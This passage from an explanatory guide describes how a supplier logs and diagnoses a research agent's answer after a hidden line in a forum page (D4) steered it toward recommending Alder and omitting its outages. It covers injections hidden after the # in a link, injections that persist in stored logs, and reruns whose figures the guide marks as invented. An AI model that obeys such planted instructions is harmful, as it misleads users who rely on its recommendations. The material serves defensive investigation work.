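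The delay matters more in a chat than in a research report that takes several minutes. Many chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so on Bedrock a user can read an entire irrelevant answer before the check flags it. The supplier can avoid this by holding back the answer until the checks finish. It could reasonably do that for purchase recommendations and skip it for simple factual questions.

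### Keeping the text the model read

If the clinic complains a week later about the answer it received, the supplier needs the text the model read. By then, the person who wrote the hidden line in D4 may have deleted it. Some websites also show different text to different visitors, so an investigator who opens the page in a browser may see only harmless remarks.

The supplier should store the complete address and the user's message along with the page, because the page itself may not contain the injected instruction. Microsoft describes a scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to a genuine news article. The link has an instruction after the # sign telling an AI assistant to summarize the article negatively. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, so neither the article nor the website's records would contain the instruction.

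For each answer, the record should also include the search queries and results, the messages between subagents, every tool call, and the versions of the model, prompt and filters. Without the versions, an investigator may rerun the question on an updated model and wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

Developers may have to set up part of this record themselves. AWS notes that if they call Bedrock's filters directly, the results don't automatically go to its monitoring service. AWS recommends storing the blocked text with the filter's full assessment, including confidence scores, so that developers can study false alarms.

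These records may contain the clinic's private files, so the supplier should restrict access to the records and delete them after a fixed period. An injection stored in the records can also still work. If an investigator asks an AI assistant to summarise the log, the assistant will read the hidden line too, so it should have no access to email or other tools.

### Diagnosing a bad answer

Suppose the clinic bought Alder, had an outage in its first week and then found the review that counted three more. It asks the supplier why the agent never mentioned them. The supplier can work through the stored record in this order:

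1. Check the agent's actions. If it sent data or placed an order that nobody wanted, suspend its tools and cancel any access it gave away. This comes first because the damage may be continuing.
2. Compare each citation with the stored text of its source. If a claim isn't in the cited document, search the other retrieved documents for it. Finding it in one of them suggests a laundered citation or an honest mix-up, and finding it in none suggests that the model misread a source or made up the claim.
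3. Check whether the supported claims are true. Look at who published each source and whether anyone independent reports the same thing, since an accurate citation may lead to a fake review.
4. Look for missing facts. If Alder's outages never reached the model, the search left them out. If the model received them and the answer omits them, continue to the next step.
5. Read every document the model received, including those it didn't cite, and run an injection detector on the stored text.
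6. Rerun the question several times with and without the suspicious text, using simulated tools so that the agent can't repeat any harm.

In the clinic's case, the first three steps reveal no problems. The agent took no unwanted action, and D1 and D2 support both facts in the answer. At the fourth step, the supplier sees that the text of D2 included the outages. At the fifth, it finds the hidden line in D4.

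The supplier still has to show that the hidden line affected the answer. In 20 reruns with the stored documents, the agent recommends Alder 17 times. Without D4, it recommends Alder 5 times. When the supplier restores D4 without the hidden line, the agent recommends Alder 6 times. These invented results suggest that the hidden line caused most of the increase, because the other remarks in D4 make almost no difference. If the agent had still recommended Alder 17 times without the line, the supplier would have had to examine the forum users' remarks about the service.

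The order of the checks can depend on the complaint. If the clinic reports a strange charge on its account, the supplier may never need to check the citations. If several customers complain about the same recommendation, the supplier can start with the documents their answers had in common.

After finding the cause, the supplier adds the case to its matched tests, in several wordings so that the agent doesn't just learn to ignore one sentence. It also searches the stored records for other answers written with D4 in the context. Any customer who received one of those answers may have been given the same advice, and the citations would have given them no reason to complain.
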